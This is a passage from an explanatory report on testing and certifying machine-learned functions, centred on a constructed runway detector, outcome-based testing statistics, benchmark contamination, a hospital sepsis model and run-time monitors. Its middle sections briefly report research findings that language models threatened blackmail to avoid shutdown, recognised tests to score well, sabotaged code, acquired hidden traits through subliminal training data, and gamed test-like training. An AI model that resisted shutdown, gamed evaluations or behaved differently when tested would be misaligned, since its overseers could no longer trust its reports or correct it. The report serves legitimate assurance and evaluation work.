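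Theory also gives a reason to expect unwanted effects. Designers usually reward something measurable that stands in for what they want. A theorem shows that if training could produce any behaviour at all, some change in behaviour would raise the measured reward and lower the true one, unless one of the two rewards was the same for every behaviour and therefore useless as a guide. Real training explores a narrower range of behaviour, so the theorem does not show that every controller will exploit its reward.

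Unwanted effects of this kind are much less likely in a runway detector, since a label gives the right answer for each training image. For a reinforcement-learned controller, the buyer should ask for the reward function and for recordings of what the trained controller does, because a set of input images would reveal little about either.

### Abilities lost in retraining

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. A network that learned all ten digits together recognised about 98% of test images. When the same kind of network learned the digits two at a time, without seeing the earlier ones again, it ended up recognising only about 20%, because it could recognise only the last pair. Mixing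 old examples into the new training reduces this forgetting.

Later training can also remove deliberately added behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a language model on documents about misaligned AI made its behaviour worse in similar settings, but that this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. A safety behaviour might disappear in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

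If the hypothetical supplier updated its detector with 2,000 images of snowy runways, the detector could get worse on wet ones. The airline could inspect all 2,000 images and find nothing wrong with them, so it would have to repeat the earlier wet-runway tests before approving the update.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a general-purpose language model on one narrow task can also change its answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples whose answers contained code with security flaws but did not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, whereas it had almost never done so before. The effect largely vanished when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for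 teaching. A reviewer who checked only the code would have found the same flaws in both datasets.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an effect that is even harder to inspect, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a language model to favour owls, had it generate lists of numbers, filtered the lists, and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12% before the training. A reviewer could not have found any mention of owls in the training data. The effect depended on both models having the same or a closely matched starting point, so a buyer who knows which pretrained model the supplier used should also ask which model generated any synthetic training data. These experiments are weak evidence about a small image detector, which can only draw outlines.

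People can also plant harmful examples in training data deliberately, and many of the same checks can help to find the results.

Training a model against a side effect can hide the problem from the test. In earlier Anthropic research, language models from several companies produced blackmail threats in fictional dilemmas, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried different ways of removing this behaviour from older Claude models. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* points out that such training also makes a good score on the test less informative.

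Other training transferred better. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in the study, examples of good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while the same responses with ethical reasoning added reduced it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens (word fragments) in which the AI advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases that imitated the test. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found, in three small experiments, that training on the reasons for a behaviour made it transfer better.

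It is still unclear how far such training carries over. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the research, traces much of the original problem to training mostly on chat conversations, which worked for chat but not when the model was using software tools. In OpenAI's experiment, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI and one trained on documents about misaligned AI scored almost the same on realistic chat and agent tests. In July 2026, Anthropic still described frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code and helped with fraud.

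A supplier of a simpler function can make the same mistake. If the hypothetical airline reported that the detector failed on 50 particular images, the supplier could train it on similar images and pass a repeat of the test without improving its performance on other images. For this reason, a buyer should withhold some failures from the supplier.

### Looking for side effects with the access available

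A buyer can run several useful checks on a delivered model without seeing the training data, although having the data would make most of them more efficient.

| Check | What the buyer needs | What the training data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests by subgroup | The function's outputs on labelled examples | Counts showing which subgroups are rare |
| Altering one cue | Its outputs on original and edited examples | Cues that never varied in training |
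| Comparing models | Its outputs, and another model for the same task | Whether the two models learned from the same examples |
| Inspecting internal features | The weights | Examples that strongly activate a feature |
| Retraining with new seeds | The data, code and settings, or the supplier's help | The buyer cannot do this alone without it |

A sample of the data or a good data card can suggest cues and subgroups to test. Without either, the buyer has to guess them from knowledge of the task.

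To stress-test a function by subgroup, testers divide the examples by a condition such as weather and calculate the error rate for each group. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final stage of training. Accuracy for one skin type, with 798 test images, varied between models more than chance would easily explain. For another, with 437 images, chance could account for most of the variation. Measuring error in small subgroups therefore takes more test examples than measuring the overall average. A clean result shows that the function performs acceptably on average in the subgroups tested, but testers cannot use it to judge performance under a condition that nobody recorded.

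Comparing independently built models requires only their outputs. Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, trained eight kinds of model to identify ship types from tracking data, then altered the data by different amounts. With large alterations, the accuracy of a random forest fell only from 100% to 99.7%, while several other models became much less accurate. Widespread disagreement between well-trained models is therefore a reason to examine the input or the models. The constructed airline could compare its detector with another supplier's and have a person look at every approach where the outlines differ.

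Agreement between models proves less than disagreement, because two models can make the same mistake. Rowe's eight models all learned from the same data, and two runway detectors might be built on the same pretrained model or trained on images from the same flight simulator. A runway outline calculated from the runway's surveyed position would be a more independent comparison.

Retraining requires the most help from the supplier. The airline's contract could require the supplier to train five more detectors with new seeds and run all six through the airline's stress tests. If the results differed widely, the delivered detector's good behaviour would be partly luck, and the airline would have to test that exact version more thoroughly. If they were similar, the training procedure would probably produce the same behaviour again under those conditions. All six detectors could still share a fault,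 just as every accurate model would have used the surgical ink. Ginjala and colleagues also warn that six runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary.

Repeated training also helps in judging a supplier's claims of improvement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a test of 1,000 items, for which the random choice of items gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs was about twice as large, so a three-point gain from one run to the next may not be a real improvement. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds means that more evidence is needed to call one model better than another.

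With access to the weights, engineers can examine the numbers inside the network while it processes an image. They might train a probe, a small extra model that predicts from those numbers whether approach lights are present. A successful probe shows that the network has information about the lights, but the detector may not use it to place the outline. To test whether it does, the engineers would have to change the numbers that carry this information and see if the outline moves. Probes can also be unreliable on new kinds of data, so *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests them on tasks that differ from their training.

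Inspecting a model's internals has exposed at least one misleading test result. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but work on its internals indicated that it got this perfect score partly because it could recognise tests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, however, lists negative results from Google DeepMind for a popular method of separating a network's internal features. A clean inspection shows only that engineers did not find the features they were looking for with the tools they used. Engineers therefore need to test the model's behaviour to check any suspicion or reassurance that an inspection gives them.

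### A cue test on the constructed runway detector

Changing one cue at a time directly tests whether a function depends on that cue. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested a language model making hiring decisions by rewriting about 1,336 inputs to strengthen or weaken one concept and measuring the change in the acceptance rate. For every concept tested, three differently worded sets of rewrites changed the rate in the same direction, which suggests that the wording mattered little.

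The airline in the constructed example suspects that its detector relies on approach lights. Its engineers take one image from each of 400 recorded approaches with the lights on and make a copy with the lights edited out. They leave everything else unchanged, including the runway, so the correct outline is the same in both images. They count an outline as misplaced if any corner is further from its true position than an agreed distance.

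| Constructed result | Correct without lights | Misplaced without lights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with lights | 352 | 36 |
| Misplaced with lights | 4 | 8 |

The detector misplaces 12 outlines with the lights (3%) and 44 without them (11%). The evidence that the lights matter comes from the 40 images where the result changed. The detector misplaced 36 of these outlines only without the lights and 4 only with them. If the lights made no difference, about half should have gone each way, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

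The editing itself might have confused the detector, for example by leaving a blurred patch. To check this, the engineers make a third copy of each image in which they leave the lights alone and edit an area of grass of the same size. This edit causes three new errors and removes two, so the lights are the likely explanation.

Of the 36 new errors, 30 come from the 100 images with visibility of 5 to 7 km, and the other six come from the 300 clearer images. The detector apparently uses the runway's outline when it can and depends on the lights when the outline is faint. An average over all 400 images would have understated the rate of new errors in haze by a factor of more than three.

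The airline now has a firm reason to exclude approaches with the lights off from its operating envelope until it has flown some. Edited images differ from photographs, and Bougacha and colleagues' experiment with five image programs showed how much an image's source can matter. The engineers could also add lights to pictures of empty fields to see whether the detector detects a runway there.

Suppose instead that removing the lights had not changed the result for any of the 400 images. The airline could then say with 95% confidence that this edit would change the result for fewer than about one in 130 similar images. That would be good evidence about approach lights in daylight at the airports in the recordings. It would not cover lights at other airports, or the tyre marks that appear in all 400 images.

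## Testing with data the supplier has never seen

The engineers who edited the approach lights out of 400 images had to suspect the lights first. They could also run the finished detector on many new approaches and count its failures, including those whose cause nobody has thought of.

### Certifying by outcome

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that such a count has to be the core of any certificate for a complex learned function. They wrote the paper to criticise a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought demanded a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They call rules on the composition of training data "at best futile", because examples influence a model unequally and in ways nobody can predict. In their view, only tests on the finished model can establish how it behaves.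 Nagy holds nearly the opposite view. (Doms worked for TÜV Austria, which sells certification, but the argument is statistical and doesn't depend on who makes it.)

Under this approach, the developer first describes the intended use precisely enough for an outsider to draw random samples from it. For the constructed runway detector, the description might be "the next scheduled daylight approach to one of the 12 listed airports, with visibility of at least 5 km". A risk analysis then sets the highest failure rates the buyer can accept, and the function is tested against those rates on independent samples. The approach is associated with TRUSTIFAI, TÜV Austria's audit catalogue. According to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which introduced the catalogue, it contains requirements meant for publication and separate instructions for auditors.

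The statistics take only a few lines. A function that fails on a fraction p of independent trials gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester rejects every p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Nothing in the formula refers to the training data. The bound is equally valid for a detector trained on perfect data, on mislabelled data or on pictures of bears.

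Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this kind of confidence describes how hard it is for an unreliable function to pass the test, not how likely the function is to be safe.

Durand and colleagues set a target of 10⁻⁴ missed runways per approach. Showing that a function meets this target takes about 30,000 approaches if none fail, about 47,400 if one fails, and about 63,000 if two fail. The tester has to fix the number of approaches and the permitted failures beforehand, because being free to stop whenever the results look good makes a good result more likely.

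If the constructed airline makes 60 suitable approaches a day and runs the detector with its display switched off, it would reach 30,000 approaches in 500 days, which is slow but possible. Outcome testing alone cannot support claims of far lower failure rates. A flight-control function with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues use the example of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per mile. Demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death, and Waymo had driven a little over 20 million when they wrote.

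### The mix of cases and the size of a trial

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. In a constructed example, a function fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 20% of rare ones. If 1% of cases are rare, it fails 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3% of the time. If 30% are rare, the same function fails 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 20% ≈ 6% of the time.

A tester who ran 300 trials at the first mix would have a 41% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly calculate an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A buyer who used the function in the second setting would see it fail 6% of the time, despite the certified bound of 1%.

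A separate bound for each kind of case would remain valid after the move, because the buyer could recombine the bounds using the new share of each kind. This is the main reason to test each of the airline's 1,024 combinations of conditions separately, but establishing a bound of 10⁻⁴ for each would take about 30.7 million trials. At 60 approaches a day, that is 1,400 years, even if every combination occurred when it was needed. If the airline wanted 95% confidence in all 1,024 bounds at once, a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the total to about 102 million trials.

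The airline could merge the combinations into ten groups that it expects to behave alike, reducing the total to 300,000. But if a group contained both easy and hard cases, its failure rate would again depend on the mix.

A different problem arises when trials are not independent. If the airline records 300 approaches and takes 100 images from each, it has 30,000 images. Treating each image as a trial would give a bound of 10⁻⁴, while treating each approach as a trial gives 10⁻². The second bound is the defensible one because images from the same approach are not independent. It is also in the right unit, since the target was a rate per approach.

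Tests of recent language models show how much the unit matters. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. Each of the five could solve every family at least once, so they mostly had the ability but applied it unreliably. A hospital that asks a model the same kind of question all day should care more about the consistency figure.

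Neither figure estimates failures in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four runs. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it deliberately changes the mix of questions.

When the detector fails, the tester also has to record whether the outline was missing or misplaced. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine records that lack this detail. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They show that an assessor who has only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data cautiously.

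Sometimes acting on the function's output makes it hard to tell whether the output was right. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation. The airline in the constructed example mostly avoids this problem by keeping the display switched off, so the output doesn't affect how the pilots fly.

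### Showing that the test data is new

The calculation also assumes that the supplier didn't train on the test examples or use them to choose between models. If it did, a test with no failures may only show that the model memorized the answers. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data can't prove that the test examples weren't in it, so the training data still matters, even though outcome testing was supposed to make it irrelevant. Suppose the hypothetical airline tests its detector on runway photographs from a public collection. The supplier may have trained on the same photographs, or may have started from a pretrained model that, unknown to the supplier, was trained on them.

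This has happened to one of the best-known tests of AI programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the problem description, but the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

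OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem to try to elicit details they should not have been able to give. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the programmer's comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce such details when given only a problem's identification number.

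None of this required access to the other companies' training data. A recited answer is strong evidence that the problem was in the model's training data, but a failure to recite it proves very little. The test also can't be used on a runway detector, which has no way to recite an answer.

The scoring was faulty too. OpenAI's engineers checked 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the whole test. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the description had never mentioned. These bad tests lowered scores, while familiar problems raised them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the test "Flawed".

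Rewording test questions gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with them contributes to a model's score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and found signs of contamination in 13.8% of its questions. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new wording was harder to follow, but the largest drops were in the most contaminated subjects.

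The best remedy is to collect the test data after the supplier has frozen the model. Nessler and colleagues insist on this order. The hypothetical airline would take delivery of the detector, hash its weights and only then start recording approaches. Images that did not exist during training cannot have been in the training data, so the airline doesn't need to see the supplier's files or trust its assurances. It doesn't matter if the supplier trained on older pictures of the same runways, as long as the certificate covers only those runways.

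The main drawback of this testing is the time it takes. An envelope that includes winter requires a test in winter, and each new version of the detector needs a new test with fresh recordings. The airline could save some effort by also running the detector on its old recordings and comparing the failure rates. If the detector did much better on the old ones, the supplier might have had them, or conditions might have changed. If the rates were similar, the airline would still have to base its bound on the new approaches, because the supplier might have had some of the old recordings.

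Even fresh data loses value with use. Nessler and colleagues count knowledge "in the heads of the involved engineers" as a leak, and a list of failed images gives engineers such knowledge. Repeated attempts are a problem even if the supplier learns nothing from them. Suppose a supplier submits 14 different inadequate detectors, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the airline tests each on new data. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a longer test after each failure.

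Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires two test datasets. Developers and testers share the ordinary test dataset so that both measure the same thing. Testers withhold the independent test dataset from developers, and it must not share any items with the training, validation or ordinary test data. It must represent operations, draw on existing planning scenarios and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It can contain synthetic data and should become more comprehensive over time.

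These rules don't guarantee the conditions the bound needs. Two neighbouring frames from the same landing are different items, so a supplier could have one and the testers the other without breaking the rule against shared items. The independent set also has to contain familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example, to show how robust the function is. Unless the testers weight the examples by how often each kind occurs in service, the share of failures in the set is not an operational failure rate. The department can at least check for overlap, because the same manual gives its testers access to the training data. The constructed airline has to rely on the order of events instead.

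The manual doesn't cover generative AI, and the Pentagon has been looking for other ways to test it. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation "harness", meaning common software that testers can plug any vendor's model into. Peck reported in Military Times that the harness has to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. It also has to simulate failing networks, run automated attacks on the models and give no vendor or type of model a systematic advantage. A common harness would make results easier to compare, but somebody would still have to keep supplying tasks that the models haven't seen.

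### Getting by with fewer trials

A buyer who cannot run 30,000 trials can also use other evidence. The usual method is Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The prior is hard to choose. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an engineer who picks a convenient distribution may build in assumptions that nobody can defend.

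Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less input from the assessor. In the version Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor states only how confident they are that the function already meets an engineering goal and what the lowest physically plausible failure rate is. The method then finds the worst prior consistent with both.

Suppose the constructed airline is 80% confident, before testing, that its detector fails at most once in 100,000 approaches, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other 20% just above 10⁻⁴, where a bad detector is hardest to tell from a good one. After n successes, the odds in favour of the good detector are

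(0.8 / 0.2) × [(1 − 10⁻⁵) / (1 − 10⁻⁴)]ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 17,300 approaches. Other starting points give very different results.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ (constructed example) | Approaches needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

If the airline started from even odds, it would need more approaches than the simple formula requires. But "confidence" has a different meaning in each method, so the comparison with 30,000 is only rough.

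If the airline starts at 80% and takes 10⁻⁷ as the lowest plausible rate, one failure raises the requirement from 17,300 approaches to about 84,700. The increase is large because the method has to allow for the possibility that a good detector would fail extremely rarely, which would make a failure strong evidence that the detector isn't good. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found that every additional failure sharply increases the testing required. They also found that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before starting. Below that level, even favourable results eventually make the assessor less confident, because a long run of successes could come from correlated tests.

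So the saving depends on whether the airline can justify its 80%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how similar systems turned out, and at simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A buyer who had examined the training data could use it to argue for a higher figure, and this seems to me the most natural way to include such knowledge in a certificate based on outcomes. But nobody has established how much confidence a good dataset should add, and an airline that relied only on the supplier's marketing would be assuming most of what it was trying to show.

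**Conformal risk control** adjusts the function instead of just measuring it. Suppose the constructed detector gives each outline a confidence score, and the display shows only outlines above a threshold. Raising the threshold can hide misplaced outlines but never add any. The airline runs n approaches, counts the number F in which the display would have shown a misplaced outline, and picks the lowest threshold for which

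(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable rate. With 1,000 approaches and α = 1%, it can accept up to nine. For α = 10⁻⁴, it needs at least 9,999 approaches and no misplaced outlines at all.

That is a third of the 30,000 in the simple bound, but the guarantee is weaker. The chance of a misplaced outline on the next approach is at most α only when averaged over all the sets of approaches that the airline might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. The method also assumes that later approaches come from the same mix as the recorded ones. The threshold lowers the risk by showing pilots an outline less often, and if the detector is poor, the threshold may hide nearly all of the outlines.

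Combinatorial selection reduces testing the most and doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate. Sixteen approaches can cover all 160 pairs of the airline's conditions, but a learned function that handles a pair badly will usually fail only some of the time. If the detector fails on a fifth of approaches to wet runways in low sun, a single such approach has an 80% chance of showing no failure. The airline would need 14 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A small set of combinations is best used to decide where to test more.

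Simulation can produce rare cases on demand. In the mixture example, 1,000 random trials at the first mix would include only about ten rare cases, and all ten would succeed about one time in nine. A tester who simulated 500 rare cases could estimate their 20% failure rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, then multiply that estimate by the true share of rare cases in the mix to find how much they add to the overall failure rate. This weighting underlies importance sampling, which Salako and Muhammad list among the methods that developers of self-driving cars use to encounter dangerous situations sooner.

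The weights correct for how often a case occurs but not for how a simulator renders it, and rendering made a large difference in Bougacha and colleagues' experiment. The airline would therefore have to fly some of the simulated situations and check that the detector fails on similar ones in flight and in simulation. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic samples and extra sampling of critical cases only with a strong mathematical argument for the particular application.

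Formal verification can prove a property without trials. Engineers might prove, for instance, that changing the brightness of a particular image by up to 5% cannot move the outline by more than a metre. The proof covers every such change, which no test could do. But it applies only to that image, and the outline may have been in the wrong place to begin with. Such a proof is more useful for supporting the airline's prior confidence, or the checking system around the detector, than for replacing test approaches.

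### The sepsis model that hospitals tested for themselves

Hospitals provide the best example of buyers testing a function whose development they couldn't inspect. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

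In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They compared its scores, which it updated every 15 minutes, with the actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

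The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic's own documents had listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated with antibiotics in time.

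The researchers needed the model's scores and their own patients' records, but not Epic's training data. They also had to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition that it considered more meaningful for patients. So some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the different definitions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites an even wider spread of results from outside tests of the same model, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

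Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train further on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

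To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Doctors could see the alerts during the test, and an alert might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers counted as signs of sepsis. The constructed airline avoids this problem by keeping its display off.

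Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) removed that problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from early 2023. It then ran the unchanged model on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. None of the test patients were in the local training data, and the hospitals had not yet decided whether to use the model.

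The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers applied. It also depended on the mix of patients. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases (4,328 of 5,832). Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. A hospital that wanted alerts mainly for the patients it admits would have to judge the model by the lower AUC.

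## Keeping the system inside its envelope in operation

A test result applies only to cases like those tested, so once a function is in service, someone or something has to detect when conditions differ from those in the test. Pilots who are busy landing can't also track haze, sun angle and runway surface. Engineers therefore often add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks during operation whether the function is within its envelope and triggers a safe response if it isn't. They call this arrangement run-time assurance.

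### How run-time assurance works

The main standard for it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards organisation ASTM International wrote with drones in mind. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The ML function proposes an output, such as a new course.
2. An input manager checks the data that the safety components will use. For example, it rejects a compass heading above 360 degrees.
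3. The monitor compares the function's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
4. Below the threshold, a switch passes on the function's output. Above it, the monitor selects a backup, and the switch passes on the backup's output instead.
5. The monitor can hand control back once the function behaves acceptably again.

The threshold has to leave enough time for the backup to work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. So the monitor has to check whether the backup could still prevent harm, not only whether harm has occurred.

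In the constructed example, the backup removes the runway outline and displays a warning. The crew then continue with their other instruments or abandon the landing. Suppose the monitor takes one second to detect a misplaced outline and the crew take three to react. At 140 knots on a 3-degree path, the aircraft descends about 15 metres in those four seconds, so the monitor must trigger at least 15 metres above the height at which a wrong outline becomes dangerous.

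The combination is safer than the function alone only if the monitor detects trouble in time, the backup is safe in the situations where the monitor calls on it, and the switch always passes on exactly one output without a jolt. The ML function no longer has to meet the usual development standards, but these other components do, at a level of rigour that depends on how much harm the function could cause. ASTM defines the region that the arrangement protects as

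D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

where each D_R is the set of conditions in which one backup is known to work, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor is known to detect misbehaviour. Suppose the constructed monitor needs satellite navigation, and the crew need at least 1 km of visibility to land without the outline. The airline can then claim protection only when it has both.

Run-time assurance also brings problems. If the function hovers around the threshold, the system may switch back and forth between the function and its backup, which ASTM tells designers to prevent. When the backup is a person, the Department of Defense (DoD) wants testers to check attention, fatigue and response time. DoD also lists the extra computing and verification among the drawbacks, and considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary in many variables and check it in real time.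 ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed function.

### Two systems that have flown

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot plays the role of the function that nobody can fully verify. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

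One rescue shows that the arrangement can work in service, but is not enough to estimate a miss rate. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but still describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, including neural networks.

Boeing has flown a learned function that needs such protection. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network trained to steer one aircraft around another, which the team demonstrated on a Cessna Caravan in Washington state in 2021. The network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most of the failures began with the two aircraft already too close. The simulation was fairly easy because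 it included only one other aircraft, which never changed course, and the network knew its exact position. The team concluded that the network needed a monitor on top of it, and left the flight data for a later paper.

Collins Aerospace built a monitor for this kind of collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a layout in which the network and a conventional planner each propose a path. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go, checks the separation and selects a plan. One of the demonstrations used a deliberately defective network. A mathematical analysis of Boeing's network also found a real defect, which was that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a separate demonstration with a network for taxiing,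 in which the monitors kept the system safe despite defects in the network.

### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check the surroundings, the function's input or its output.

| Check (constructed example) | Method | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| World conditions | Compare visibility, sun angle and airport with the approved envelope | A newly resurfaced runway, if nobody listed tyre marks |
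| Resemblance to known data | Measure how unusual the image is | A familiar-looking image that the detector gets wrong |
| Output against physical limits | Compare the outline with the runway's calculated position and width | An error smaller than the uncertainty in the aircraft's position |

Engineers can write a check on world conditions as ordinary software and verify it by ordinary methods. The check is only as reliable as the airline's envelope and instruments. For instance, an airport's visibility report may be half an hour old.

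Checks on the output can catch an error whatever caused it. If the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide should appear 45 pixels wide from 2 km away. If satellite navigation gives a distance of 2 km and the outline is 90 pixels wide, either the distance or the outline is wrong. But an airline needs the detector because it cannot always calculate the outline exactly, so in practice this kind of check catches large errors and misses small ones.

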